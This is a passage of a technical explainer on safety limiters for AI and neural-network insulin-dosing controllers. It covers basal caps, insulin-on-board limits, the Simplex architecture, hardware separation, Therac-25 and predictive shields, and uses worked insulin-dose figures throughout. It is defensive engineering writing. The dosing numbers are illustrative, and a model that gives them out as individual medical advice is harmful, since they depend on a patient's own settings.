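The lower of the two multiples sets the cap, and which one is lower can change during the day. iAPS's *OpenAPS Main Settings*, the manual page for another app with the same defaults, describes someone scheduled to receive 1 unit an hour from midnight, 2 from 6 p.m. and 1.5 from 9 p.m. At 7 a.m., three times the day's highest rate is 6 units an hour, but four times the current rate is 4, so the cap is 4. At 7 p.m., four times the current rate is 8, but three times the highest rate is still 6, so the cap is 6. For someone with the same basal rate all day, the cap is always three times that rate. This limits the person in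 the worked example to 0.25 units per cycle instead of 0.33.

These multiples are rules of thumb for keeping any excess small enough to offset with food. AndroidAPS's limit on microboluses has a clearer rationale. By default, a microbolus can be no larger than 30 minutes of basal insulin, half the insulin currently needed, or the remaining room under the limit on insulin on board, whichever is least. Users can raise the 30-minute limit, but the manual advises against going above 90 minutes because the app might then be unable to make up for a fall in glucose by stopping basal insulin.

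These limits still depend on correct settings. If the person in the example actually had a correction factor of 75 instead of 50, the permitted 3.0 units would lower glucose by 225 mg/dL, from 260 to 35.

### Hospital drug libraries

Many hospital infusion pumps take their limits from a drug library, a file that lists the concentrations and dose limits for each drug. Pharmacists usually write it with nurses and physicians, starting from drug labeling and dosing references and then adjusting the limits to how their hospital uses the drug. One drug may have several entries because patients in intensive care get higher doses than those on a general ward, and children need separate limits. An entry typically has soft limits around the usual range, and some also have a hard upper limit.

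The hospital can then use the pumps' logs to revise the library. If nurses often override a soft limit for doses that turn out to be appropriate, the limit is probably too tight. If they often cancel or correct the dose after a warning, the limit is catching real errors.

Drug libraries mainly guard against programming mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or the wrong units, so their hard limits tend to be well above normal doses. This leaves room for a nurse to treat an unusually sick patient. For example, a library might set a hard limit of 2 micrograms per kilogram per minute for a vasopressor that most patients receive at less than 0.3. This is too loose for a closed-loop controller, which could raise a patient's rate from 0.1 to 1.0 without reaching the hard limit. A soft limit helps only if someone is there to respond to the warning. A designer who reuses a drug library for an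 AI controller should add a limit relative to the patient's current rate.

### Making room for meals

The rule in the worked example does not account for meals. If someone's glucose is at the target of 110, the permitted insulin on board is zero, even if they are about to eat a large dinner. Hu and Li add the insulin needed for the announced carbohydrates to the limit. Bertachi and colleagues instead change the limit during the day.

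They build on an earlier design called the SAFE ("safety auxiliary feedback element") layer, which limits insulin on board without cutting the dose directly. When estimated insulin on board exceeds the limit, the layer raises the controller's glucose target by up to 350 mg/dL. If the target rises from 100 to 450, a reading of 200 is far below target, so the controller cuts insulin. The layer also accounts for how fast insulin on board is rising, which lets it act up to about ten minutes before the estimate reaches the limit.

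Bertachi and colleagues limit insulin on board between meals to 1.3 times the amount that the person's usual basal rate would produce. From 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., they lower the limit to 1.1 times. For someone whose basal rate is 1 unit an hour, these limits allow about 0.8 units above the basal level during the day and 0.3 units at night.

A meal bolus pushes the estimate well above this limit, so the SAFE layer stops automatic delivery until the estimate comes back down. To check whether the bolus was large enough, the algorithm waits 1.5 minutes for each gram of carbohydrate, or 90 minutes after a 60-gram meal. If glucose is above 150 mg/dL at that point, it raises the limit to the current insulin on board, unless the usual limit is already higher. The controller can then replace insulin as it wears off. The usual limit returns once glucose falls below 140 mg/dL.

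Bertachi and colleagues tested these rules by comparing four versions of the same controller on simulated adults over 14 days. The simulation included three meals a day, errors of up to 15% in counting carbohydrates, and changes in how the body absorbed food and responded to insulin. The glucose figures in the table are medians, and the episode counts are totals for all the simulated adults.

| Limit on insulin on board | Mean daytime glucose (mg/dL) | Daytime above 180 mg/dL | Daytime episodes below 70 mg/dL | Night episodes below 70 mg/dL |
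|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | 5.3% | 112 | 11 |
| Fixed | 136 | 7.3% | 4 | 4 |
| Changes between day and night only | 143 | 9.1% | 4 | 0 |
| Changes between day and night, and after meals | 140 | 7.9% | 3 | 0 |

Having any limit at all made by far the largest difference. The stricter night limit seems to have prevented the four remaining night episodes, and the meal rule slightly reduced the time spent above 180 mg/dL. These smaller gains are based on a handful of simulated events, and Bertachi and colleagues say the method needs clinical trials. They also note that it may not suit a system whose users don't announce meals, since the limit would stay low after they ate.

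### Using the SAFE layer with a trained model

All three remaining daytime episodes came from meal boluses. The SAFE layer changes only the target for continuous delivery, so it can't reduce a bolus. This gap matters more if a trained model chooses the boluses.

In *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems*, Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues (2024) used simulated adults to test a neural network that chooses insulin boluses. When a detector reported a meal, the network chose one of 15 bolus sizes, which depended on the patient's daily insulin needs and current glucose. Separate rules reduced some boluses to allow for earlier ones, and a safety layer called SAFE could then cut the continuous insulin. The virtual patients spent 0.9% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 0.1% when they announced their meals and used a standard bolus calculator.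 The detector also reported some dinners that had not happened, and the researchers link these false alarms to eight episodes of low glucose. A hard limit on a network's boluses requires checking each one before it reaches the pump.

The SAFE layer also works only if the controller responds to a higher target by giving less insulin. The conventional controller that Bertachi and colleagues used does this because of its formula. They suggest that the layer can be added to any control algorithm, but a neural network might respond unexpectedly to an unusual target.

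Hu and Li's method avoids this problem by multiplying the controller's output by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls when insulin on board exceeds its limit. In their main simulation, this raised the lowest glucose from 41.8 to 72.6 mg/dL, while the highest rose only from 210.7 to 214.8. That test also used a conventional controller, but the multiplication would reduce a neural network's dose in the same way.

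### When limits are too tight

A tight limit can cause harm that builds up slowly. In Bertachi and colleagues' simulation, the limit that changed after meals prevented nearly all the low glucose but raised average daytime glucose by 23 mg/dL. They consider the result acceptable because it is still within the American Diabetes Association's recommendations for most adults. Even so, long periods of high glucose can damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves, so the lowest limit isn't necessarily the safest.

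A limit can also become too tight as the patient's needs change. Ozaslan and colleagues note that insulin needs drop in the first trimester of pregnancy and rise from the middle of pregnancy onward. The recommended glucose range is also narrower during pregnancy, at 63 to 140 mg/dL instead of 70 to 180. A cap based on the basal rate from early pregnancy could hold back insulin that the patient needs a few months later.

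If a pump keeps stopping short of the dose people need, they may also work around the limit by giving extra boluses by hand or announcing carbohydrates they have not eaten. Under a rule like Hu and Li's, a false carbohydrate entry raises the limit and leaves the device with an inaccurate record of the person's meals.

The FDA recommends that a device tell the user when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without achieving its goal. For the person in the worked example, this might happen if glucose were still 260 after half an hour at the cap. The limit might be too low, but the tubing could also be blocked, or the person might have forgotten to announce a meal. The user should check for a blockage or a missed meal announcement before anyone raises the limit.

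### Who may change a limit

AndroidAPS divides control of the limits between the user and the software. Users choose their own maximum basal rate, up to a fixed ceiling for their type of patient. The manual suggests four times the highest rate in their schedule. Users can also change the multiples of three and four that the app takes from OpenAPS, though the manual advises against this unless they really need to and know what they are doing. In a hospital, the pharmacy usually controls the drug library, and a nurse at the bedside can't edit it. The FDA asks manufacturers to state the range and increments of every setting that users can change.

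Anyone who sets a limit also needs to know what it means. The AndroidAPS manual's description of the microbolus algorithm gives the highest permitted limit on insulin on board as 12 units for an adult and 3 for a child, but a table on the same page gives 22 and 7. The limit also covers only basal insulin with the app's older algorithm, but includes boluses with the microbolus algorithm. Someone who switches algorithms and keeps the same number therefore ends up with a different limit.

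The settings used to calculate a limit need as much protection as the limit itself, because a controller that could change them could loosen its own limit. In the worked example, changing the correction factor from 50 to 25 would double the permitted insulin on board from 3.0 to 6.0 units. Lowering the target from 110 to 80 instead would add 0.6 units.

AndroidAPS allows a mild form of this. Its Autosens function estimates how sensitive the wearer currently is to insulin and adjusts the basal rate to match. The app calculates the cap on each microbolus from the adjusted rate, so the cap rises when Autosens raises the rate. If a trained model makes such adjustments, the limiter should use values that the patient or clinician has approved and the model can't change.

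## Keeping the limiter independent of the AI

Preventing the model from changing the limiter's settings removes one way to bypass a limit. The limit can still fail if the controller and the limiter depend on the same processor, clock or record of past doses, because a single fault could disable both (a common-cause failure).

Faults that affect both the AI and the limiter can cancel most of the limiter's benefit. Suppose the AI issues a dangerous command on one day in 1,000, and the limiter is out of order on one day in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, they coincide about once in a million days. If a tenth of the dangerous commands come from a fault that also disables the limiter, a dangerous command gets through about once in 10,000 days, a hundred times as often.

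Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum note in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (2012) that Canadian regulation requires a nuclear plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, and that similar rules are common elsewhere. A pump worn on the body has less room for duplicate equipment, so its designer has to choose how much separation to build in.

### Four places for the limiter

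The further the limiter sits from the controller, the more faults it survives, but the less it usually knows about the patient.

| Location | Faults it survives | Faults that defeat it | Cost | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the controller's optimization | Poor tuning; extreme readings that call for too large a dose | Any bug or crash in the controller | Almost none | Everything the controller sees |
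| Separate software module, same processor | Any wrong number from the model | Operating-system crash, overwritten memory, stopped clock | Extra design and testing | Nearly everything the controller sees |
| Second processor in the actuator | Crash or takeover of the controller's processor | False data from the controller; faults in the actuator's own software | Extra chip, power and code | Delivered dose; patient data only if something sends it |
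| Hardware circuit | All software faults | Faults in the circuit; harmful doses below its limit | Extra parts; hard to change after manufacture | Motor movement, elapsed time and little else |

Ozaslan and colleagues' pregnancy system uses the first option. Its controller takes the limits into account while choosing a dose, so it can plan around them. But the same code computes the dose and enforces the limits, so a bug in that code can break both.

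A separate module checks the final number, however the model arrived at it. But if the module and the model share a processor, the module may stop when the model's software exhausts the memory or freezes the operating system. A hypervisor, a small program that divides one chip between several operating systems and keeps them apart, reduces this risk. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran neural networks under Linux in one partition and put sensing, actuation and safety checks in another. An attacker who took over the Linux partition would still have no direct access to the actuator, although both partitions depended on the same chip. The researchers tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover.

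They used one chip because separate computers duplicate hardware, which is a poor fit for a small robot or a wearable pump. However, some insulin systems already have a second processor. OpenAPS runs outside the pump, and the pump enforces its own maximum basal rate even if the computer running OpenAPS malfunctions. A processor in the pump can also count the insulin it delivers, but it has to get glucose readings from elsewhere. If the controller sends them, a faulty controller can send false ones. A direct link from the sensor avoids this.

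A hardware limiter could be a circuit that counts the motor's steps and cuts its power when the count for the past hour gets too high. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) proposes putting the trusted part of a system in a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task. Operating-system faults then can't affect the trusted part.

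However, a fixed circuit has to suit every wearer. A SmartGuard user at the top of the dose range takes 250 units a day, or 10.4 an hour on average, so the circuit must allow at least that much. At that rate, a child who needs 8 units a day would receive a full day's insulin in 46 minutes. A hardware limit therefore works best as a backstop behind a tighter software limit based on the patient's own settings.

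A limiter can also be split between two places. *Safety layer for integrated insulin delivery system* (Budiman, 2011), a patent application assigned to Abbott Diabetes Care, describes one part between the glucose sensor and the controller and another between the controller and the pump. The first can modify readings and the second can modify commands, partly according to how much insulin the pump has delivered. Neither requires changes to the controller, so a manufacturer could replace the controller and keep the safety layer.

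Budiman's design has two weaknesses as a limiter. If a command exceeds the pump's maximum rate, the layer can spread the same amount over a longer time, which limits the rate but not the total. The layer's output part also sends feedback to its input part, which can use that feedback to alter the readings the controller receives. A fault in the layer could therefore give the controller a false reading and then let the resulting dose through.

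### The Simplex architecture

A limiter can only pass, reduce or refuse the controller's commands. The Simplex architecture adds a second, simpler controller that can take over. Engineers originally used this architecture to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems without relying on those controllers.

Sha explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that hasn't been proved correct and a slow one that has. A checker accepts the fast program's list if it arrives on time and is in order, and otherwise uses the slow program. The result is always correct, even if the fast program has many bugs.

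Checking a dose is harder than checking a sorted list, because a device often can't tell whether a dose is right. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still keep the patient safe after the dose. If it might not, the system rejects the command. Otherwise, it gives the command the benefit of the doubt. For insulin, the steps could be as follows:

1. The high-performance controller, such as a neural network, takes the latest glucose reading and commands a dose.
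2. The simple controller computes its own command. This might be the scheduled basal rate, or no insulin if glucose is low.
3. The decision module estimates what would happen if the pump delivered the network's dose and the simple controller then took over.
4. If the patient would stay safe, the pump delivers the network's dose. If not, it follows the simple controller's command.
5. The simple controller stays in charge until the decision module finds it safe to switch back.

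*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable region as the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. Its example is a rover whose simple controller just brakes. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v² ÷ (2a) to stop. If it is moving at 2 meters per second and can slow by 1 meter per second each second, it needs 2 meters. The decision module must hand control to the simple controller while the nearest obstacle is still further away than that.

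Insulin on board has a similar stopping distance, because it keeps lowering glucose after the pump returns to the basal schedule. Suppose a person has a glucose reading of 220 mg/dL, a correction factor of 50 and 1.5 units on board, not counting scheduled basal insulin. If the pump returns to the basal schedule now, glucose should still fall by 75, to 145. A safety threshold of 70 leaves room for another 75 mg/dL, or 1.5 units. The decision module would reject a command for 4 units. It would accept one for 1.4 units, although that would bring glucose down to 75, well below the target of 120, because Simplex keeps the patient out of danger but doesn't ensure good treatment.

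### Switching back, and trusting the simple controller

In the original Simplex design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. A pump worn for years would then lose most of the benefit of the AI after one bad command. But if the module switched back as soon as the network produced an acceptable command, control might switch back and forth every few minutes. Phan and colleagues propose switching back only when the state is well inside the safe region, or when a simulation predicts no new takeover for some time. They used the simulation method for an artificial pancreas. In the insulin example, the module might take over when predicted glucose falls below 70 and return control to the network only once it exceeds 100.

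Their design also retrains the network while the simple controller is in control, using the rejected commands as examples of what to avoid. The retrained network still has to pass the same check, so the safety argument doesn't depend on the retraining having worked. However, the argument requires knowing the full state of the system. Phan and colleagues note that reconstructing missing information from past measurements is error-prone. An insulin pump has to do this because its glucose reading is delayed, it has only an estimate of active insulin, and it can't measure how much food the wearer has yet to absorb.

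Engineers disagree about how much proof the simple controller needs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that puts most of the verification effort into the simple controller and the switching logic, and another that requires no assumptions about the simple controller's safety. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues show that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the simple controller is safe. This could matter in medicine because nobody can prove in advance that a basal schedule will suit someone who is ill or has just exercised.

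Every version needs a working decision module. Sha lists three conditions: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the trusted parts, the trusted parts must run on time, and they must work correctly despite every fault the designer has planned for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the safety guarantee holds only if the simple controller and decision module run in every control cycle. An operating-system crash that stops either one removes the protection. A late output from the neural network is easier to handle, because the decision module can switch to the simple controller when the network misses a deadline.

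Venugopalan and colleagues' GlucOS applies Simplex in insulin research. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex more generally, as a way to restrict what a learned controller may do without verifying the controller itself.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, shows the danger of having one program both control a device and check it. It treated patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a far stronger electron beam, which struck a metal target on a turntable to produce the X-rays. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the full beam could reach the patient directly.

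The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but on the Therac-25 the manufacturer left much of that work to software. Between 1985 and 1987, six patients are known to have received massive overdoses, and at least three died from them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in their 1993 investigation.

In one of the faults they describe, the software checked the turntable's position only if a variable was not zero. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to this variable to keep it above zero. But the variable occupied a single byte, which can hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. An operator who pressed a button at that moment could start treatment with the turntable in the wrong place.

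Another fault appeared when an operator quickly corrected the treatment type on the screen. The Therac-20's software contained the same error, but its protective circuits stopped the beam, so the error blew fuses instead of harming patients. Years of safe use had therefore shown that the hardware worked, but gave little evidence about the software that replaced it. A manufacturer could make the same mistake by removing a limiter because an AI controller has a good record, when the limiter may be the reason for that record.

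### Pacemakers and dialysis machines

Pacemakers have long had a hard limit outside their main control system. A failed component could make an early pacemaker fire far too fast, which can trigger a fatal heart rhythm. Manufacturers responded with runaway-rate protection, which caps the pacing rate. Boston Scientific's pacemaker manuals describe a version that works independently of the main pacing circuitry and holds the rate to about 205 pulses a minute. Clinicians can't reprogram it. The company says it covers most single-component failures but doesn't guarantee that a runaway can never occur.

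A resting patient may need only 60 pulses a minute, so pacing at the cap of 205 could still do harm, but the circuit can enforce the cap without any information about the patient. The device suspends the cap only while doctors use very fast pacing to test the heart. A designer who allows such an exception has to make sure the controller can't invoke it.

In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) extend this kind of separation to a complete Simplex design. They put protection in hardware so that it survives faults in the operating system and the microprocessor. They applied the design to a pacemaker, but used an inverted pendulum for the tests in which they deliberately introduced faults.

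Hemodialysis machines, which clean the blood when the kidneys fail, separate the two functions more fully. The machine mixes and heats a fluid that flows past the patient's blood, with a membrane between them. Fluid that is too hot or has the wrong salt concentration can destroy red blood cells. IEC 60601-2-16, the international safety standard for these machines, calls for a protective system independent of the one that controls the fluid's temperature and composition. A typical machine has a second temperature sensor and a second conductivity sensor, which indicates salt concentration. If either reading is out of range, the machine sounds an alarm and diverts the fluid from the membrane.

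Dialysis machines also test their protective systems before treatment. Without such a test, a broken limiter may go unnoticed until the controller issues a dangerous command. An insulin pump could run a similar test by sending its limiter an excessive command while the motor is disconnected.

Insulin delivery is harder to protect in this way. A dialysis machine can measure the fluid before it reaches the patient and divert it if something is wrong. An insulin pump can measure the dose beforehand, but whether that dose is safe depends on what is happening in the wearer's body.

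### How a limiter loses its independence

A limiter that runs on its own processor still isn't independent of the AI if both rely on the same information. For example, a false reading from a shared glucose sensor can make the controller and the limiter err in the same direction. A cap on insulin units per hour still works in that case because it doesn't use glucose readings.

The clock matters because insulin on board depends on elapsed time. Suppose the pump has just delivered 4 units and the clock jumps forward by four hours. With a four-hour duration setting, both the controller and the limiter count almost none of that insulin as active. The controller may order another dose, and the limiter's insulin-on-board check would not block it. An elapsed-time counter that nobody can reset would prevent this, even if the displayed time changes when the wearer travels.

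The dose history creates a similar problem if the controller writes it, because the limiter can't account for a dose that the controller delivers but fails to record. The limiter should keep its own record, preferably based on the motor's movement. A mismatch between the two records can then trigger an alarm.

A typing error in the settings can also affect both the controller and the limiter. For the person in the earlier worked example, entering a correction factor of 5 instead of 50 would raise the permitted insulin on board from 3 units to 30 and make the controller calculate doses ten times too large. Giving the limiter its own copy of the setting doesn't help if both copies come from the same entry. A second source can catch the error. One rule of thumb estimates the correction factor by dividing 1,800 by the units of insulin a person takes in a day. Someone who takes 36 units should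 have a correction factor near 50, so the device could refuse a value of 5.

Updates can undo a separation that was sound when the device shipped. If one software package replaces both the controller and the limiter, a single faulty release can break both. A designer can give the limiter its own update package and require separate approval for it. The FDA recommends that manufacturers have a process for noticing changes to third-party components and checking whether the device still meets its specifications. It also asks them to consider both individual faults and how faults might interact.

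To look for common-cause failures, a designer can list everything the limiter needs in order to stop a dose and trace each item back to its origin. These questions cover the usual suspects:

- **Sensors:** Does at least one limit still work if the patient's readings are wrong or missing?
- **Clock:** What happens to both components if the time jumps forward, jumps back or stops?
- **Memory:** Can the controller's software overwrite the limiter's code, settings or stored values?
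- **Processor and power:** If the controller crashes, restarts or drains the battery, does the limiter keep running, or does the actuator stop accepting new commands?
- **Dose history:** Does the limiter measure what the actuator delivered, or does it rely on the controller's record?
- **Configuration:** Can one wrong entry or corrupted file make the controller's dose larger and the limit looser?
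- **Updates:** Can one package, password or signing key change both components?
- **Shared code and people:** Do both use the same dosing library, or did one team write both from the same mistaken specification?
- **Bypass:** Is there any path to the actuator, such as a service mode or manual bolus, that avoids the limiter?

For each shared dependency, the designer can separate the limiter from the AI or add a limit that doesn't rely on that dependency. Some sharing will remain, because a wearable pump usually has one battery, one motor and one glucose sensor.

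### Omnipod 5 and Medtronic

Independence is hard to judge from outside, as public documents on two marketed insulin systems show. In its summary for the FDA (2025), Insulet describes the Omnipod 5 pump and bolus calculator as "functionally independent" of the algorithm that automates insulin delivery. Medtronic describes its SmartGuard algorithm as embedded in the pump's firmware. From these descriptions, Omnipod 5 appears to have the more independent design.

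Insulet also installs its algorithm on the Pod, the wearable pump, and that copy controls insulin delivery in automated mode, so the algorithm runs on the pump in both products. "Functionally independent" may mean only that the pump can work without the algorithm, as it does in manual mode, when it follows the user's basal program. That is useful if the algorithm has to be turned off, but it doesn't establish that the pump would stop an excessive command from an algorithm that is still running.

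According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, Medtronic's low-glucose suspension works only in manual mode, so it doesn't supervise SmartGuard's automatic doses. It is also part of the same pump firmware. An earlier SmartGuard summary, also reproduced by Innolitics (2025), mentions several layers of safeguards within the algorithm against giving too much or too little insulin, but doesn't explain how they work.

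The two companies' summaries don't give enough detail to answer most of the checklist questions. Neither states whether the algorithm and the pump's own limits share a processor or memory, or whether the pump keeps a separate dose count for checking commands. Insulet updates the algorithm over the air, but its summary doesn't say whether the same update can change the pump's limits.

These omissions don't show that either design is unsafe. US rules for these controllers require manufacturers to document how they control each hazard and to validate those controls, and the FDA can review far more than the public summary contains. To find out how independent a limiter is, a hospital or researcher would have to ask the manufacturer for the system architecture and the results of tests in which the controller fails while the pump is running.

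## Limits based on the patient's predicted response

A cap on units per hour allows the same dose whether the wearer has just eaten dinner or finished a run. A limit on insulin on board fits the patient better because it roughly forecasts glucose. It assumes that each unit of active insulin will lower glucose by the correction factor and that nothing else will affect it. For someone at 180 mg/dL with 3 units on board and a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, the forecast is 30 mg/dL, so the limiter blocks any extra insulin. But if that person ate 60 grams of carbohydrate 20 minutes ago, 3 units may not be enough.

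A shield is a limiter that uses the patient's current or predicted state to block or replace a learned controller's action. It can account for food and whether glucose is rising or falling, but it needs more information than a cap does, and any of that information can be wrong. Some shields apply fixed rules to the latest reading. Others simulate each command before allowing it, or keep glucose within a region that, according to a mathematical proof, it will not leave.

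### Rules based on the latest reading

Many pumps can already suspend insulin when glucose falls below a threshold. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, modeled a rule-based shield on this feature and tested it on simulated patients. It has three rules:

- When glucose is below 70 mg/dL, the shield blocks every bolus and has the patient eat a snack of about 15 grams of carbohydrate.
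- When glucose is below 100 and falling, it blocks every bolus.
- When glucose is above 250 and less than 2 units of insulin are on board, it makes the controller give a bolus.

Sarkar's safety layer, described earlier, has a similar rule but acts only when glucose is falling fast.

These rules check only the latest reading, its trend and the estimate of active insulin, so testers can try every combination of inputs. But they don't guarantee anything about future glucose levels. The person at 180 mg/dL with 3 units on board triggers none of them, so the shield would allow another bolus even with no food to offset it. And once glucose is below 100 and falling, insulin already in the body may lower it to well below 70 whatever the shield does.

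The rule for high glucose does more than limit doses, because it adds insulin. If a faulty sensor reads 260 when the true value is 90, the shield forces a bolus the patient doesn't need, even if the controller commanded zero insulin.

### Simulating each command first

A predictive shield estimates what each possible command would do to the patient's glucose. In the simulator that Kwon and colleagues built, basal insulin is fixed and the controller recommends boluses and meals. Their predictive shield works in five steps:

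1. The controller gives each possible action a probability. An action is a bolus size combined with a meal size, and either can be zero.
2. The shield takes the most probable bolus sizes and pairs each one with every meal size.
3. For each pair, a neural network forecasts the patient's glucose, up to two hours ahead.
4. The shield marks an action as unsafe if the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat below 180.
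5. It lowers the probability of the unsafe actions, and the controller picks from the adjusted list.

Two fixed rules back up the forecast. When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield promotes rescue carbohydrates and discourages any bolus. Between 70 and 180 mg/dL, it discourages all but the two lowest bolus settings.

The threshold is 80 rather than 70 to leave room for error in the forecast. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast has at least a 95% chance of never being more than 10 mg/dL too high, any action whose forecast stays at or above 80 has at least a 95% chance of keeping true glucose at or above 70 for the forecast period. This probability applies to a single decision, so the theorem alone would allow about 14 misjudged decisions among the 288 made in a day.

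The condition may also fail in practice. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at 10 mg/dL, about twice the network's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL on simulated days held back from training. In a separate test on unseen data, the average error for type 1 diabetes was 13 mg/dL in virtual adults, 16 in adolescents and 30 in children. Only overestimates matter for hypoglycemia, but if even half of the children's errors were overestimates, the margin would often be too small.

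A two-hour forecast also ends while the insulin is still acting. About 32% of a bolus remains after two hours if insulin acts for four, according to the formula for insulin on board given earlier. After a 3-unit bolus, almost 1 unit would still be active when the forecast ends, enough to lower glucose by another 48 mg/dL. A command could therefore pass with a final forecast of 100 mg/dL and still take someone down to 52 mg/dL if they had no food left to absorb.

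### Why this shield is not a hard limit

As built, the predictive shield makes unsafe actions less likely but does not forbid them. Suppose the controller would choose a dangerous bolus 90% of the time. The mildest penalty in Kwon and colleagues' main tests divides the weight of that bolus by about 150, which leaves a 6% chance that the controller gives it. With the strictest penalty, the chance is about one in 360,000. Lowering the probability of the checked actions also makes the unchecked ones, whose effects have not been simulated, relatively more likely. To make the shield a hard limit, a designer would have to remove every unsafe or unchecked action from the list and specify what to do if no actions remain.

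Kwon and colleagues also switched off the predictive check when glucose was between 60 and 80 mg/dL and relied on the controller, because small amounts of noise in this range made the shield trigger rescue carbohydrates repeatedly. Below 70, a separate rule in their simulator rejects all boluses. Between 70 and 80, the system only discourages larger boluses, even though a mistake there could quickly cause hypoglycemia.

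A limiter with a learned predictor is no longer fully deterministic in the sense defined earlier. Nobody can test every input to a neural network, and retraining can change its decisions even if nobody changes a rule. The network in this shield also adjusts to each patient. It combines learned glucose patterns in the proportions that best fit that person's recent data, so two people with the same reading can get different decisions. This adjustment makes the forecast more accurate, but an engineer who replays an incident needs the patient's earlier data as well as the reading at the time.

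A designer can keep a deterministic limit by applying fixed caps after the predictive shield. If the network wrongly approves a 6-unit bolus, a 1-unit cap still applies. The shield can then only add to the restrictions the caps impose.

### Results on new simulated patients

Kwon and colleagues mainly tested whether a controller that is safe for one patient stays safe for others. They trained controllers with eight reinforcement learning algorithms designed to respect safety constraints during training. Each controller learned from a single virtual patient and then treated nine new ones of the same age group and type of diabetes for seven simulated days.

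Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patients' glucose in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL for 83% to 89% of the time. On new patients, this fell to between 74% and 78%. The eighth algorithm did badly on both groups. The decline occurred even though the simulator rejected any bolus given when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, within an hour of the last bolus, or after the eighth of the day.

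The table shows how the two shields changed the results for virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. CPO and PPO-Lag are two of the eight algorithms. Kwon and colleagues report low events (below 70 mg/dL) and high events (above 180 mg/dL) as percentages.

| Algorithm | Shield | Time in range | Low events | High events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO | Rule-based | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
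| CPO | Predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag | Rule-based | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag | Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The predictive shield gave the best time in range, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that fixed rules trade one risk for another. However, the rule-based shield prevented more low glucose, which is the more urgent danger and the usual reason for having a limiter. With CPO, it allowed a third as many low-glucose events as the predictive shield.

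Blocking insulin may not have caused the high glucose under the rule-based shield. Kwon and colleagues describe a cycle in which a forced correction lowers glucose too far, the shield calls for food, and glucose shoots up again. A limiter that only withheld insulin could not start this cycle. Because all three rules ran together, the results don't show how well the blocking rules would work alone.

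The predictive shield's network also received the time and size of the next scheduled meal, information a real device might lack. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. They report larger gains in time in range for the same two algorithms, about 14 percentage points, but in simulated type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin.

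The predictive shield intervened in 17% to 34% of decisions, depending on the algorithm, and the rule-based shield in 19% to 31%. At 30%, a device on a five-minute cycle would override its controller about 86 times a day. A shield that intervenes this often takes over much of the controller's work, so its own errors matter more. The predictive shield still relies on the controller to propose actions, so it did little to improve the algorithm that performed badly on every patient. It was also slow. A set of simulations took 10 to 11 seconds for most algorithms without a shield, about 33 seconds with the rule-based shield, and 330 to 434 seconds with the predictive one. A server could run the predictive shield within a five-minute cycle, but a pump has a much less powerful processor.

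### A region that glucose should not leave

Instead of forecasting each command, a designer can try to prove that glucose will stay within a range for as long as insulin delivery follows certain rules. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, do this for a range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. Their proof uses the Bergman minimal model, which describes the body with three equations:

```
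dG/dt = −S × G − X × (G + Gb) + D
dX/dt = −P2 × X + P3 × I
dI/dt = −n × (I + Ib) + u / V
```

G is how far glucose is above its usual fasting level, Gb. X is the strength of insulin's action on glucose, and I is how far insulin in the blood is above its usual level, Ib. Food adds glucose at the rate D, and the pump delivers insulin at the rate u. The other letters are constants that differ from person to person.

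The method uses the glucose level to set a target for insulin action, uses that target to set one for insulin in the blood, and then chooses a pump rate between zero and the pump's maximum. Singh and colleagues show that if certain conditions hold, glucose always turns back before leaving the range. Two of these conditions concern the edges of the range. The figures below are for their example patient, whose fasting glucose is 80 mg/dL, and omit the full conditions' allowances for tracking and estimation errors.

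- **At 180 mg/dL,** insulin must lower glucose faster than food raises it. If a meal adds up to 3.6 mg/dL a minute, insulin action has to exceed 3.6 ÷ 180, or 0.02 per minute.
- **At 70 mg/dL,** the body must raise glucose faster than the remaining insulin lowers it. The average constant S is 0.028, and glucose is 10 below the fasting level, so the body raises it by 0.28 mg/dL a minute. Insulin action has to be below 0.28 ÷ 70, or 0.004 per minute.

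The pump can't remove insulin, so it has to stop early enough for the insulin action to fall from the upper edge to the lower one. In the average patient, the action declines by about 2.5% a minute once insulin in the blood is back to its usual level. At that rate, falling from 0.02 to 0.004 takes more than an hour. Singh and colleagues therefore add conditions on how fast the body clears insulin and on whether the pump can deliver enough to cover the largest meal.

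### What the guarantee assumes

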